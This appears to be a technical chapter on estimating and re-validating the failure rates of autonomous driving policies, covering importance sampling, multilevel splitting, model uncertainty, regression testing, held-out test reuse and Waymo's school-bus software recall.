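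A team can learn more from a search that finds no failures if it knows what the search can find. It can check this by running the same search on a policy with a known fault, such as the crosswalk car that ignores people on the kerb. If the search misses that fault in the time allowed, finding nothing in the new policy means very little. If it finds the fault quickly, the team has some evidence that the new policy doesn't share it. The partly trained policies that Uesato and colleagues used to guide their tests would also suit this check.

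### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

In the grid search from 1 to 100 m, the car hits the pedestrian in 17 of 100 runs. Its true collision rate is 3.2 in 100,000, more than 5,000 times lower. The share of grid runs that end in a collision depends on which distances the tester includes, and would have been 34% if the grid had stopped at 50 m.

Failure counts can also be misleading when comparing two policies on the same tests. The gentler policy, which brakes at 4.5 m/s² and needs 22 m to stop, would hit seven times as many people on the street as the harder-braking policy, but it fails in 21 of the 100 runs, compared with 17. The count understates the difference because it gives every distance the same weight, and the four extra failures are at 18 to 21 m, where people step out much more often than at the shorter distances.

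The probability of the most likely failure isn't a substitute for the failure rate either. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* says that it bounds the likelihood of failures, which is true of each failure separately but not of their combined probability. With the detector whose misses are independent, the car has about 3.5 collisions per 100,000 step-outs. With the detector whose misses come in runs, the most likely failure is only about three times as likely, but the car has roughly 800 collisions per 100,000 step-outs because it can fail at almost any distance. To calculate the failure rate from the results of a search, a tester has to weight each failure by how often it would occur in real traffic divided by how often the opponent chose it.

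## Estimating how often a policy fails

The easiest way to give every situation its proper weight is to draw drives at random from the traffic model. In this method, called direct sampling or Monte Carlo simulation, the tester draws n drives, counts the failures and divides by n. The estimate is right on average, however complicated the policy is, but a single estimate is precise only if n is very large.

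### Counting failures in random drives

Give each drive a score of 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the failure probability is P, the scores have a variance of P(1 − P), and the average of n scores has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). An error of one in 10,000 is negligible for a policy that fails half the time and enormous for one that fails once in 100,000 drives. For rare failures, the relative error is therefore more useful. It is the standard error divided by P:

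√((1 − P) / (nP)) ≈ 1 / √(nP)

Since nP is the expected number of failures, precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. *Policy Validation* gives an example in which 10,000 runs of its aircraft policy produce three collisions, so the relative error is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 collisions per 10,000 runs. The lower limit is impossible, which shows that the usual formula is unreliable with so few collisions.

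Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 3.2 million runs for the car in the pedestrian example. If each run takes 2.5 seconds, which is how long the car needs to stop, one computer will need three months to finish them.

### Weighting drives that the tester chose

Importance sampling draws the drives from a proposal distribution Q, in which failures happen more often than in the traffic model P, and then corrects for the change. To derive the correction, start with the failure probability as a sum over all possible trajectories:

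P_fail = Σ 1{τ fails} × P(τ)

Multiplying each term by Q(τ)/Q(τ), which equals 1, changes nothing:

P_fail = Σ 1{τ fails} × [P(τ)/Q(τ)] × Q(τ)

The sum is now an average over trajectories from Q, and the tester can estimate it from n of them:

P_fail ≈ (1/n) × Σ 1{τᵢ fails} × w(τᵢ), with w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ)

The estimate weights each failure by the ratio w. If the proposal produces a trajectory 1,000 times as often as real traffic would, a failure on that trajectory counts as a thousandth of a failure. When all the randomness comes from disturbances, w is the product of p(x)/q(x) over the time steps, so the tester can calculate it without knowing how the policy works. The only strict condition is that Q must assign nonzero probability to every failure that is possible under P.

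Some proposals are much better than others. The ideal one contains only failures, in the same proportions as in the traffic model:

Q\*(τ) = 1{τ fails} × P(τ) / P_fail

Dividing P(τ) by this gives a weight of exactly P_fail for every failure, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula contains P_fail, the number the tester is trying to find, and it requires knowing beforehand which trajectories fail. It is still useful as a guide, because it shows that a good proposal concentrates on failures and samples likely failures more often than unlikely ones.

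For the aircraft, *Policy Validation* comes close to the ideal by using dynamic programming to find the states with a high probability of collision and starting more runs there. This produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from direct sampling. The estimate was close to its final value within 10,000 runs, while direct sampling took up to 50,000. A driving policy faces far too many states for dynamic programming.

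The chapter also advises against a proposal in which every run ends in a collision. Unlike the ideal proposal, a real one relies on a guess about where the failures are, and runs just outside that region help to check the guess.

### The pedestrian example in 450 runs

In the pedestrian example, the most likely failure is a step-out just under 18 m ahead. An obvious proposal is therefore a bell curve centred on 18 m with the same standard deviation as before, 8 m. Dividing the original curve by this one gives the weight:

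w(D) = exp(−(D − 50)²/128 + (D − 18)²/128) = exp((D − 34)/2)

Here are six invented draws from the proposal. The last column gives the weight multiplied by 100,000, or zero if the car stops in time.

| Step-out distance | Collision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 27 m | no | 0 |
| 22 m | no | 0 |
| 19 m | no | 0 |
| 16 m | yes | 12.3 |
| 13 m | yes | 2.8 |
| 8 m | yes | 0.2 |

The average contribution is 2.6 collisions per 100,000 step-outs, compared with a true value of 3.2. Getting this close with six runs is luck, and the variance shows how much luck. For a single run, it is

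E_Q[1{D < 18} × w²] − P_fail²

Because w² × Q = w × P, the first term is the integral of w(D) × p(D) over distances below 18 m. Multiplying the two functions out gives e¹⁶ times a bell curve centred on 82 m, and 18 m lies eight standard deviations below that centre. So the first term is

e¹⁶ × Φ(−8) = 8.89 million × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

where Φ(−8) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than eight standard deviations below its mean. Subtracting P_fail², which is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance of about 4.52 × 10⁻⁹, or 4.5 times P_fail². The relative error after n runs is √(4.5/n), which is 87% for six runs and 10% for about 450.

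Direct sampling needs 7,000 times as many runs to match the precision this method reaches with 450. At 2.5 seconds per run, direct sampling would take three months, while this method takes 19 minutes. With only 450 direct runs, the tester would have a 1.4% chance of seeing any collision.

### Learning where to test

The tester could centre the proposal on 18 m only because they already knew the answer. The cross-entropy method finds a good proposal automatically. It draws a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. The fitting uses the weights, so the proposal moves towards failures that are likely in real traffic, not just severe ones.

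Suppose the program starts with the original bell curve, keeps the 10% of runs with the smallest gap and leaves the standard deviation at 8 m. With large enough batches, the centre moves from 50 m to 36 m, then to 23.5 m, and then to 16.2 m, which is the average distance in a collision. The final proposal is as good as the one centred on 18 m. The early batches don't have to include any collisions, because the program only has to measure how close each run came to one.

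A single bell curve can't describe a proposal for a long drive, in which the best disturbance depends on what has happened so far. Reinforcement learning can help here by training an opponent, as in adaptive stress testing. If the opponent knew the failure probability from every state, it could follow the ideal proposal one step at a time:

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s)

where s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. For example, if a pedestrian's turn towards the road raises the chance of a collision from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the opponent should make that turn ten times as often as real pedestrians do. Over a whole drive, the ratios cancel, and every failure ends up with the same weight, P_fail.

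*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this rule. The method starts with rough guesses of the failure probabilities, improves each state's guess using the guess for the next state, and adjusts the opponent as it goes. In a small grid world where the agent failed in about 4 of 1,000 episodes, it settled on the right answer after 552 episodes, while direct sampling took 19,306. The proof that it reaches the right answer covers only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table.

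A team that has already trained an opponent by adaptive stress testing can also reuse it to estimate the failure rate. Lipkis and Agogino use the opponent's learned behaviour as the proposal distribution and weight each failure by p/q. This works provided that the opponent chooses its actions partly at random and hasn't settled on one kind of failure.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting needs no formula for the proposal. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities.

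In the pedestrian example, the program draws 1,000 step-outs and keeps the 100 that leave the smallest gap, which will be under about 21.7 m. It copies these until it has 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting changes that would take the gap back above 21.7 m. The changes follow the traffic model, so likely step-outs remain more common than unlikely ones. The program then keeps the closest 10% of the new set, and so on. The limits for the next stages are 13.4, 7.3 and 2.2 m, and about 32% of the runs in the final stage end in a collision. The estimate is

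0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 3.2 in 100,000

If the runs in each stage were independent, 5,000 runs would give a relative error of about 20%, while direct sampling would need nearly 800,000 runs for the same error. In practice, the copies resemble one another, and the program has to simulate several changes to each copy before they differ enough, so the method needs more than 5,000 runs.

Splitting takes more runs than a well-placed bell curve, but it can find failures in regions that no simple curve would fit. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a research review that involved people from the industry, recommends a version called subset simulation for estimating the failure probability of black-box driving systems. Practitioners replied that they already use similar techniques, and that the main limitation is the large number of variables in a realistic scenario.

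### Three methods from 2018 to 2023

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving policies, one of which steered from simulated camera images. The tested car shared 2 km of a simulated Californian motorway with five others. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars, and the tester could vary those cars' starting positions and speeds, as well as 404 of the network weights. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold such as 0.14 s.

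The learned proposals boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. They produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. The gain in precision was smaller for the policy that used lidar instead of camera images. At the 0.14 s threshold, 100,000 direct runs gave an estimate of 20 events per million runs with a standard error of 14, while 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave 19.8 with a standard error of 8.9.

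Learning that proposal also took 100 batches of 5,000 runs. If the team had spent all 600,000 runs on direct sampling, the standard error would have been about 5. The method is therefore worth using only when events are rarer, when learning takes fewer runs, or when the team can reuse the proposal. For the camera-based policy, learning took only about 20,000 runs, followed by a test of 50,000.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) introduced neural bridge sampling, a refinement of multilevel splitting. The method multiplies the probability of each run by exp(−β × distance from failure), rather than discarding every run above a limit, and raises β in stages. With β at 0.1, a step-out that leaves a gap of 32 m keeps 4% of its original weight. The method uses the slope of the safety measure to move runs towards failure.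 It also trains a neural network to reshape the distributions of neighbouring stages until they overlap well, because the ratio between two stages is hard to estimate when they barely overlap.

The most relevant test compared two policies for a simple car-racing game. Their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899, but one had a disastrously low score in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs and the other in about 0.95. With the same number of simulations, direct sampling had a typical relative error of about 100% for both policies, which was too high to distinguish them. Ordinary splitting was hardly better. Bridge sampling reduced the error to 48% and 35%, enough to identify the safer policy. But the cars drove alone on a random track, which is much simpler than driving in traffic.

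The best-known result is from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained simulated traffic to behave normally almost all the time and to make a dangerous move at carefully chosen moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because so few moments matter. Dense reinforcement learning removes the other moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so training attributes a crash only to decisions that could have contributed to it. In the simpler task, this discarded 99.3% of time steps. For the main task, the reward came directly from the variance of the estimated failure rate, so the traffic learned to make the estimate precise and not merely to cause crashes.

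On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million drives of 400 m. With the trained traffic it crashed about once in 300 drives, and weighting the results recovered the original rate. Feng and colleagues could check this because their simulator was fast enough for 234 million direct runs. Those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the reference rate itself has a relative error of around 16%.

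To reach the same precision, direct sampling needed 190 million drives, while the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The advantage shrinks on longer drives, falling on a three-lane road from 2,300 times for 400 m drives to 940 times for 25 km drives.

The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates became stable after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, around 100,000 times fewer than direct testing would need. Nobody drove the 20 million or more direct tests, so these estimates have no independent check like the one in simulation. The researchers varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, not conditions such as weather.

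### Commercial planners and outside testers

Until recently, researchers had tried these methods almost exclusively on simple or open-source driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the first use of two of them on a commercial planner, from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the tester adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

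| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

Diffusion-based failure sampling works much like the cross-entropy method. It keeps the 30% of error sequences that leave the smallest gap, trains a diffusion model to generate similar ones, and repeats. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat one pattern, but they were more varied and far more probable under the error model. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of the nine collisions it found, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

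None of these percentages is a failure rate for the truck because, despite its title, the study doesn't weight its failures. Weighting them would require the diffusion model's probability of generating each error sequence, which diffusion models don't readily provide. By the zero-failure formula, the direct runs alone put the collision probability in this scenario below about 0.15%.

Even that limit depends on an assumed error model. Warner and colleagues treat the model as the worst performance a sensor's specification allows, and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. Their argument is doubtful if real errors last for several steps, because the model gives each step its own random error. In the pedestrian example, consecutive missed detections raised the collision rate from 3.5 to about 800 per 100,000.

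*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes that independent organisations make such estimates before a large release. A competency test, similar to a driving test for people, first checks basic skills in set scenarios. A "driving intelligence test" then puts the policy in simulated traffic, uses importance sampling to make dangerous events more frequent, and estimates the crash rate. It treats the whole ADS as a black box.

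This study is the most direct attempt to turn the method into a public test. Several researchers, including Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, worked on both it and the 2023 study, so it isn't independent confirmation of the earlier results. Part II applies the framework to an open-source ADS. Testing a commercial system would still require the company's agreement.

### A precise figure that is far too low

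Suppose the car in the pedestrian example has another fault. When someone steps out more than 80 m ahead, the software labels them as a signpost and keeps that label until the car hits them. Under the traffic model, this happens in 8.8 of every 100,000 step-outs, so the true collision rate is 12.0 per 100,000 instead of 3.2.

The proposal centred on 18 m produces a distance above 80 m about once in 200 trillion runs. A tester who does 450 runs will therefore report around 3.2 collisions per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 3.8. The method is unbiased, because the average over an endless series of tests would equal the true rate of 12.0, but almost every feasible test would give an estimate near 3.2. The confidence interval would not reveal the error, because the tester calculates it from the same runs.

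The other methods can make this mistake too. Multilevel splitting by gap size would move towards close step-outs and away from the signpost fault, because the gap is large right up to the distance at which the fault appears. Feng and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained their simulated traffic on its own tests instead of on tests from a fixed strategy. The number of simulated crashes rose during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

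Importance sampling may also have missed some failures in the 2018 results. For the camera-based policy, O'Kelly and colleagues report estimates at four danger thresholds, and importance sampling gave a lower figure than direct sampling at all four. The largest difference was 19 against 43 events per 100,000 runs, or about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons use the same runs, so they are not independent and the pattern could be chance, but missed failures would also produce it.

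One way to check for missed failures is to compare the estimate with the results of direct runs. In the pedestrian example, 100,000 direct runs would contain about 12 collisions instead of the expected three, so the tester would know the estimate was too low. This works if the missed failures are common enough to appear in a direct sample of practical size.

A check that takes less computation is to average the weights of all the runs, including the safe ones. The average should be 1, because the weights only redistribute probability. In the 450 runs centred on 18 m, it will usually be around 0.2, so the runs represent only about a fifth of all step-outs. The estimate for close step-outs can still be good, but the tester has learned almost nothing about the other four fifths.

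The best remedy is to search widely for different kinds of failure first, then build a proposal that covers all of them. If half the runs come from a bell curve centred on 18 m and half from one centred on 80 m, about 540 runs are enough for a 10% relative error in the full rate of 12.0. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) develops such mixtures for problems with many variables, on the grounds that a system usually has far fewer kinds of failure than disturbances. One of its tests uses an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) instead uses a neural network to map the simulation outcomes into a simpler space and places the proposal there.

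The proposal should also include ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who concentrates on swerving trucks and children running into the road could miss most crashes of that kind.

### Weights over long drives

A weight is a product with one factor for every disturbance, and products of many factors can vary widely. Suppose the opponent in the pedestrian example also shifts 90 other disturbances that don't affect the collision, such as small movements by distant cars, by 0.3 standard deviations each. Each shift multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.09, or about 1.09, so all 90 multiply it by about 3,300. The tester would then need 1.8 million runs instead of 450 for a 10% relative error, losing most of the benefit of importance sampling.

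With unstable weights, a few runs can determine the whole estimate. Testers can detect this by calculating the effective number of failures:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

where both sums cover only the runs that failed. In the original 450 runs, about 225 end in a collision, and together they are worth about 82 equally weighted ones. If a single run supplied half of the total weight, the effective number could be at most four, however many collisions the tester had found.

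A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the weights are stable, because a run with a huge weight may not have been sampled yet. Repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers, including the search for a proposal, shows the real spread of the results better. If five repetitions each have an estimated error of 10% but their results differ by a factor of three, the error estimates are too low.

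The way to prevent the problem is to alter as little as possible. In the method of Feng and colleagues, the traffic behaves normally at most moments, so most factors equal exactly 1 and add no noise. O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the average of each network weight to shift by at most 0.01, partly for this reason and partly to keep the other drivers realistic. The drawback is that the proposal can't move far towards the failures. Xu and colleagues set a minimum probability for the opponent to choose each disturbance, which caps the factor at every step. Even with a cap of 2, the product can exceed 1,000 after ten steps.

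Some recent work aims for guarantees that hold for a limited number of runs, whereas the usual confidence interval is only an approximation for large samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with such a guarantee, which limits how far the estimate may be from the true failure probability at a given confidence level. The guarantee still applies only to the failure probability under the traffic model that the tester supplied.

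### When the traffic model is wrong

The traffic model is itself an estimate. After 200 measured step-outs, for example, its standard deviation could still be from about 7.2 to 8.8 m. With importance sampling, the tester can easily check how much this uncertainty affects the estimated failure rate by keeping the same 450 runs and recalculating only the weights, with the new traffic model in the numerator.

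| Assumed standard deviation | Collisions per 100,000 step-outs | Relative sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 m | 0.4 | 11% |
| 8.0 m | 3.2 | 10% |
| 8.8 m | 14 | 9% |

The last column is sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of simulations. A hundred times as many runs would cut it to about 1% in every row. The differences between the rows are model error, which more runs wouldn't change. In this example, model error spans a factor of about 30, so the tester should spend any remaining money on watching more pedestrians rather than on more simulations.

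Reporting only the middle row, as "3.2 with an error of 10%", would be misleading. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions can make people overconfident in the tested system. They suggest calculating the highest failure probability across a set of plausible models, which would be 14 in the table.

A simple average over the plausible models would hide this range. O'Kelly and colleagues weren't sure of any single model of human drivers, so they trained several and drew drivers from a distribution fitted to all of them. This makes the traffic more varied but still produces one probability, and its standard error doesn't measure how much that probability would change if one driver model were right and the others wrong.

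Recalculating the weights also can't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² but the real car brakes at 5, some runs that ended safely should have ended in a collision, and changing a run's weight doesn't change its outcome. The tester has to correct the simulated braking and run the simulations again.

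## Validating a policy again after it has been changed

Testers have to run their simulations again whenever the policy changes. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the network, so it can alter what the car does in situations unrelated to the reason for the change. The old policy's failure rate may therefore not hold for the new one.

The changes that matter most for safety usually start with a failure that somebody has found, in simulation or on the road.

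### From a failure to a fix

The signpost fault in the pedestrian example makes the software label anyone who steps out more than 80 m ahead as a signpost, so the car hits them. Engineers might first learn of it on a test track, when the car hits a dummy that stepped out 85 m ahead.

After a crash, engineers first try to reproduce it in the simulator with the same version of the software the car was running. If the simulated car stops in time, the simulator is missing whatever caused the crash, and they have to correct that before going on. Otherwise every later version of the policy will also pass, whether or not the fault has been fixed.

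The team then varies the distance, the light, the background and the pedestrian's clothes, and finds that the car fails at every distance above 80 m, whatever the pedestrian wears. The team now has a class of failures to repair instead of a single crash. Without this step, it might only teach the policy to brake for a pedestrian in a grey coat at 85 m.

The engineers can retrain the policy or restrict where it drives. A restriction is quicker, and here it could mean keeping the car off long, straight streets. Waymo similarly added more weather-related constraints to its maps after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). But a restriction works only if the car, or somebody supervising it, can determine when it applies.

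If the engineers retrain, they have to test the new policy on the signpost fault and on everything the old policy could do. Rerunning old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything is called regression testing. Suppose retraining removes the signpost fault, but the network now takes 0.1 s longer to identify anyone, so the car needs 19.2 m to stop instead of 18 m.

| Collisions per 100,000 step-outs | Old policy | New policy |
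|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian more than 80 m ahead | 8.8 | 0 |
| Pedestrian close to the car | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Total | 12.0 | 5.9 |

The new policy has half as many collisions, but it hits nearly twice as many of the people who step out close to the car. It would pass every test built around the signpost fault. Random runs would rarely reveal the problem either, because at close range the two policies' outcomes differ only when somebody steps out between 18 and 19.2 m ahead, which happens about once in 36,500 step-outs.

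A regression suite can find the problem with little compute if it includes scenarios that the old policy only just passed. With a pedestrian 19 m ahead, the old policy stops a metre short and the new one hits the pedestrian at 1.5 m/s. Comparing margins works even better than comparing pass/fail results. With a pedestrian 50 m ahead, the remaining gap shrinks from 32 to 30.8 m, and it shrinks by the same 1.2 m in every other run at that speed in which both policies stop.

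Somebody then has to decide whether halving the total justifies the extra risk at close range. If they decide it does, a cautious team updates a few cars first and watches for the old failure and for new ones before updating the rest.

### Training on the failures

There are strong reasons to train a policy on the failures found in testing. Dangerous situations are so rare in ordinary data that training on a few hundred known failures can improve a policy more than thousands of hours of uneventful driving. In the NeuroNCAP tests, training on scenes that targeted two planners' weaknesses roughly halved their collision rates. Leaving a known fault in a car just to reserve those failures for testing would also be hard to defend.

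Scenarios used to retrain a policy no longer provide independent evidence of its safety. Training adjusts the weights until the policy handles the situations in the training data. A policy that then passes one of these scenarios may have learned to recognise distant pedestrians, or just to brake on that particular street. The test can't distinguish the two, as Uesato and colleagues found with one of their humanoid agents.

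Such scenarios still belong in the regression suite because a failure on one probably means that the fault has returned. But a pass is weak evidence of how the policy will behave in situations outside the training data.

Small variants of a training scenario are also weak tests. If engineers make 20 versions of one recording, train on ten and test on the other ten, the policy has already trained on the street, lighting and parked vans in the test. They should split the data by recording, or better still by street and day, before training starts.

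### Nineteen passes out of nineteen

Suppose a team has 38 independent cases of the signpost fault. It trains on half of them and holds back the other 19, and the new policy passes all 19. The zero-failure calculation then gives an upper limit F on its failure rate:

(1 − F)¹⁹ = 0.05

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 0.146

After passing all 19 tests, the policy could still fail in up to about 15% of such situations, at 95% confidence. (The approximation 3/n gives 16%, which is slightly too high because the failure rate isn't small.) If the change had removed only nine tenths of the failures, leaving a failure rate of 10%, the policy would still have a 14% chance of passing all 19 tests. Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 59 passes without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

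To count as independent, the 19 cases have to be drawn separately from the situations that make up the class, in the proportions in which those situations occur in traffic. Nineteen edits of one recording may provide little more evidence than a single test.

How serious a 15% limit on the failure rate is depends on how common the situation is. People step out more than 80 m ahead in 8.8 of every 100,000 step-outs, so the remaining fault would cause at most about 1.3 collisions per 100,000 step-outs. Waymo's vehicles, however, encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to the company's safety chief, quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If a fix applied to only 1,000 of those encounters, a 15% failure rate would mean nearly 150 violations every week.

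After the policy passes the test, the team may want to retrain it on all 38 cases. The extra data would probably make the policy better, but the team would then be releasing a policy that hasn't been tested, with no unused cases left to test it on.

### How often a test set can be used

Held-out scenarios stop being independent evidence once the developers use the results to change the policy. A tester can make a set last longer by telling the developers only whether the policy passed. Suppose a policy must get through all n held-out scenarios, and the developers submit new versions until one does. The only news they ever receive is "failed", so they would have built the same versions in the same order whatever the set contained. The versions therefore remain independent of the scenarios. If k versions all have failure rates above F, the chance that any of them slips through is at most

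k × (1 − F)ⁿ

Setting this to 5%, with F at 1%, gives the size of the set:

| Versions the developers may submit | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 100 | 757 |

Allowing ten attempts takes fewer than twice as many scenarios as allowing one, but the tester must fix the number of attempts beforehand and keep to it. The argument also fails if the developers learn which scenarios they failed, because every possible list of failures could lead to a different next version. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) presents a more flexible scheme in which the tester reveals more than a pass or a fail but adds random noise to some of the answers.

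It is less clear how much harm reuse does in practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) tested image classifiers on a new set of pictures, after years in which researchers had compared classifiers on the same ones. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder pictures rather than reuse. This is reassuring for a benchmark with tens of thousands of pictures that is scored by average accuracy. It is much easier to overfit to a few hundred driving scenarios with a target of zero failures, because developers can patch the failures one by one.

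A company with cars on the road can avoid the question by refreshing the set. Each month, it can take new scenarios from drives more recent than any in the training data and move the old ones into training or the regression suite. But ordinary drives contain few dangerous moments, so the tester also has to run a new search for failures, starting from recordings that the developers haven't used.

### What carries over from the earlier version

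Validating from scratch after every update would be wasteful, because most updates change little. Bayesian inference can take earlier evidence into account. The assessor states how probable each failure rate seemed before the new tests, then revises those probabilities using the results. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and a convenient guess can make the policy look much safer than the evidence warrants.

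Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements that the assessor can defend, and takes the worst case on everything else. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) apply it to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose the assessor is confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than ε. The new policy then gets through n test drives without a failure. The probability that its failure rate is no higher than some larger limit p is at least

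θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula comes from assuming the worst case. If the policy is as good as the assessor believes, its rate is exactly ε, the highest that belief allows. If it isn't, its rate is just above p, which makes the fault as hard as possible to detect.

For example, suppose the old version of a policy completed 30,000 representative drives without a failure, which supports a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose the engineers are also 95% sure that the update did no harm. Each belief has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are right with a probability of at least 90%, which gives θ. Treating a confidence level as a probability is a simplification. The team wants to be 95% sure that the new version fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 drives.

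| Confidence that the update did no harm | θ | New drives needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 830 |
| 85% | 80% | 1,731 |
| 55% | 50% | 3,270 |

The zero-failure formula requires 2,995 drives without earlier evidence. Earlier evidence reduces that number by nearly three quarters if the update is well understood, but does not reduce it if the update is doubtful.

The result depends on the figure in the first column. For a small change to a hand-written rule, an engineer can read the code and see what it affects. For a retrained network, the best support for the figure may be the developer's record of past updates. If one in 20 of those updates had made some behaviour worse, 95% would be defensible, at least for updates of the same kind. The method also assumes that the drives are independent, that they represent the driving the policy will do, and that the assessor didn't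 base θ on the same drives.

A single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable case is then that a "good" policy never fails, which the failure has ruled out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also assuming a minimum failure rate that no real vehicle could go below.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the full range of probabilities for the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. For example, suppose there was a 90% chance that the old version's failure rate was one in 10,000 drives and a 10% chance that it was one in 100. Starting from these figures, 830 drives without a failure would raise confidence in the lower rate to 99.997%,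 because a policy that fails once in 100 drives would almost certainly have failed by then. But if the update had reduced the higher rate to slightly more than one in 1,000, the same 830 drives would support a confidence of only 95%, because a partly repaired fault is less likely to show up in testing.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

A seemingly unrelated software update caused Waymo's trouble with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote and filed with NHTSA, Waymo traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature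 had not caused this before the release.

The first event Waymo knows of took place on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and on 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The company updated its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

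The violations continued. The Austin school district recorded one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Blad reports that by late January the district had counted 23 since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Both districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travel to and from school, which would not have required changing the driving policy.

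At least one later violation had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's software prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving policy alone, with correct answers from the remote assistant, would have missed this failure.

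On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations NHTSA identified came after the date on which Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

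The fact that most of the violations NHTSA counted came after the update is weaker evidence than it seems that the update failed. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA's count covers more than 30 school weeks afterwards, the rate of violations could have fallen by two thirds and most of them would still have come after the update. However, Waymo meant the update to stop the violations altogether, so a two-thirds reduction would still fall short of its aim. An outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, as well as how many they passed, to judge how well it worked.

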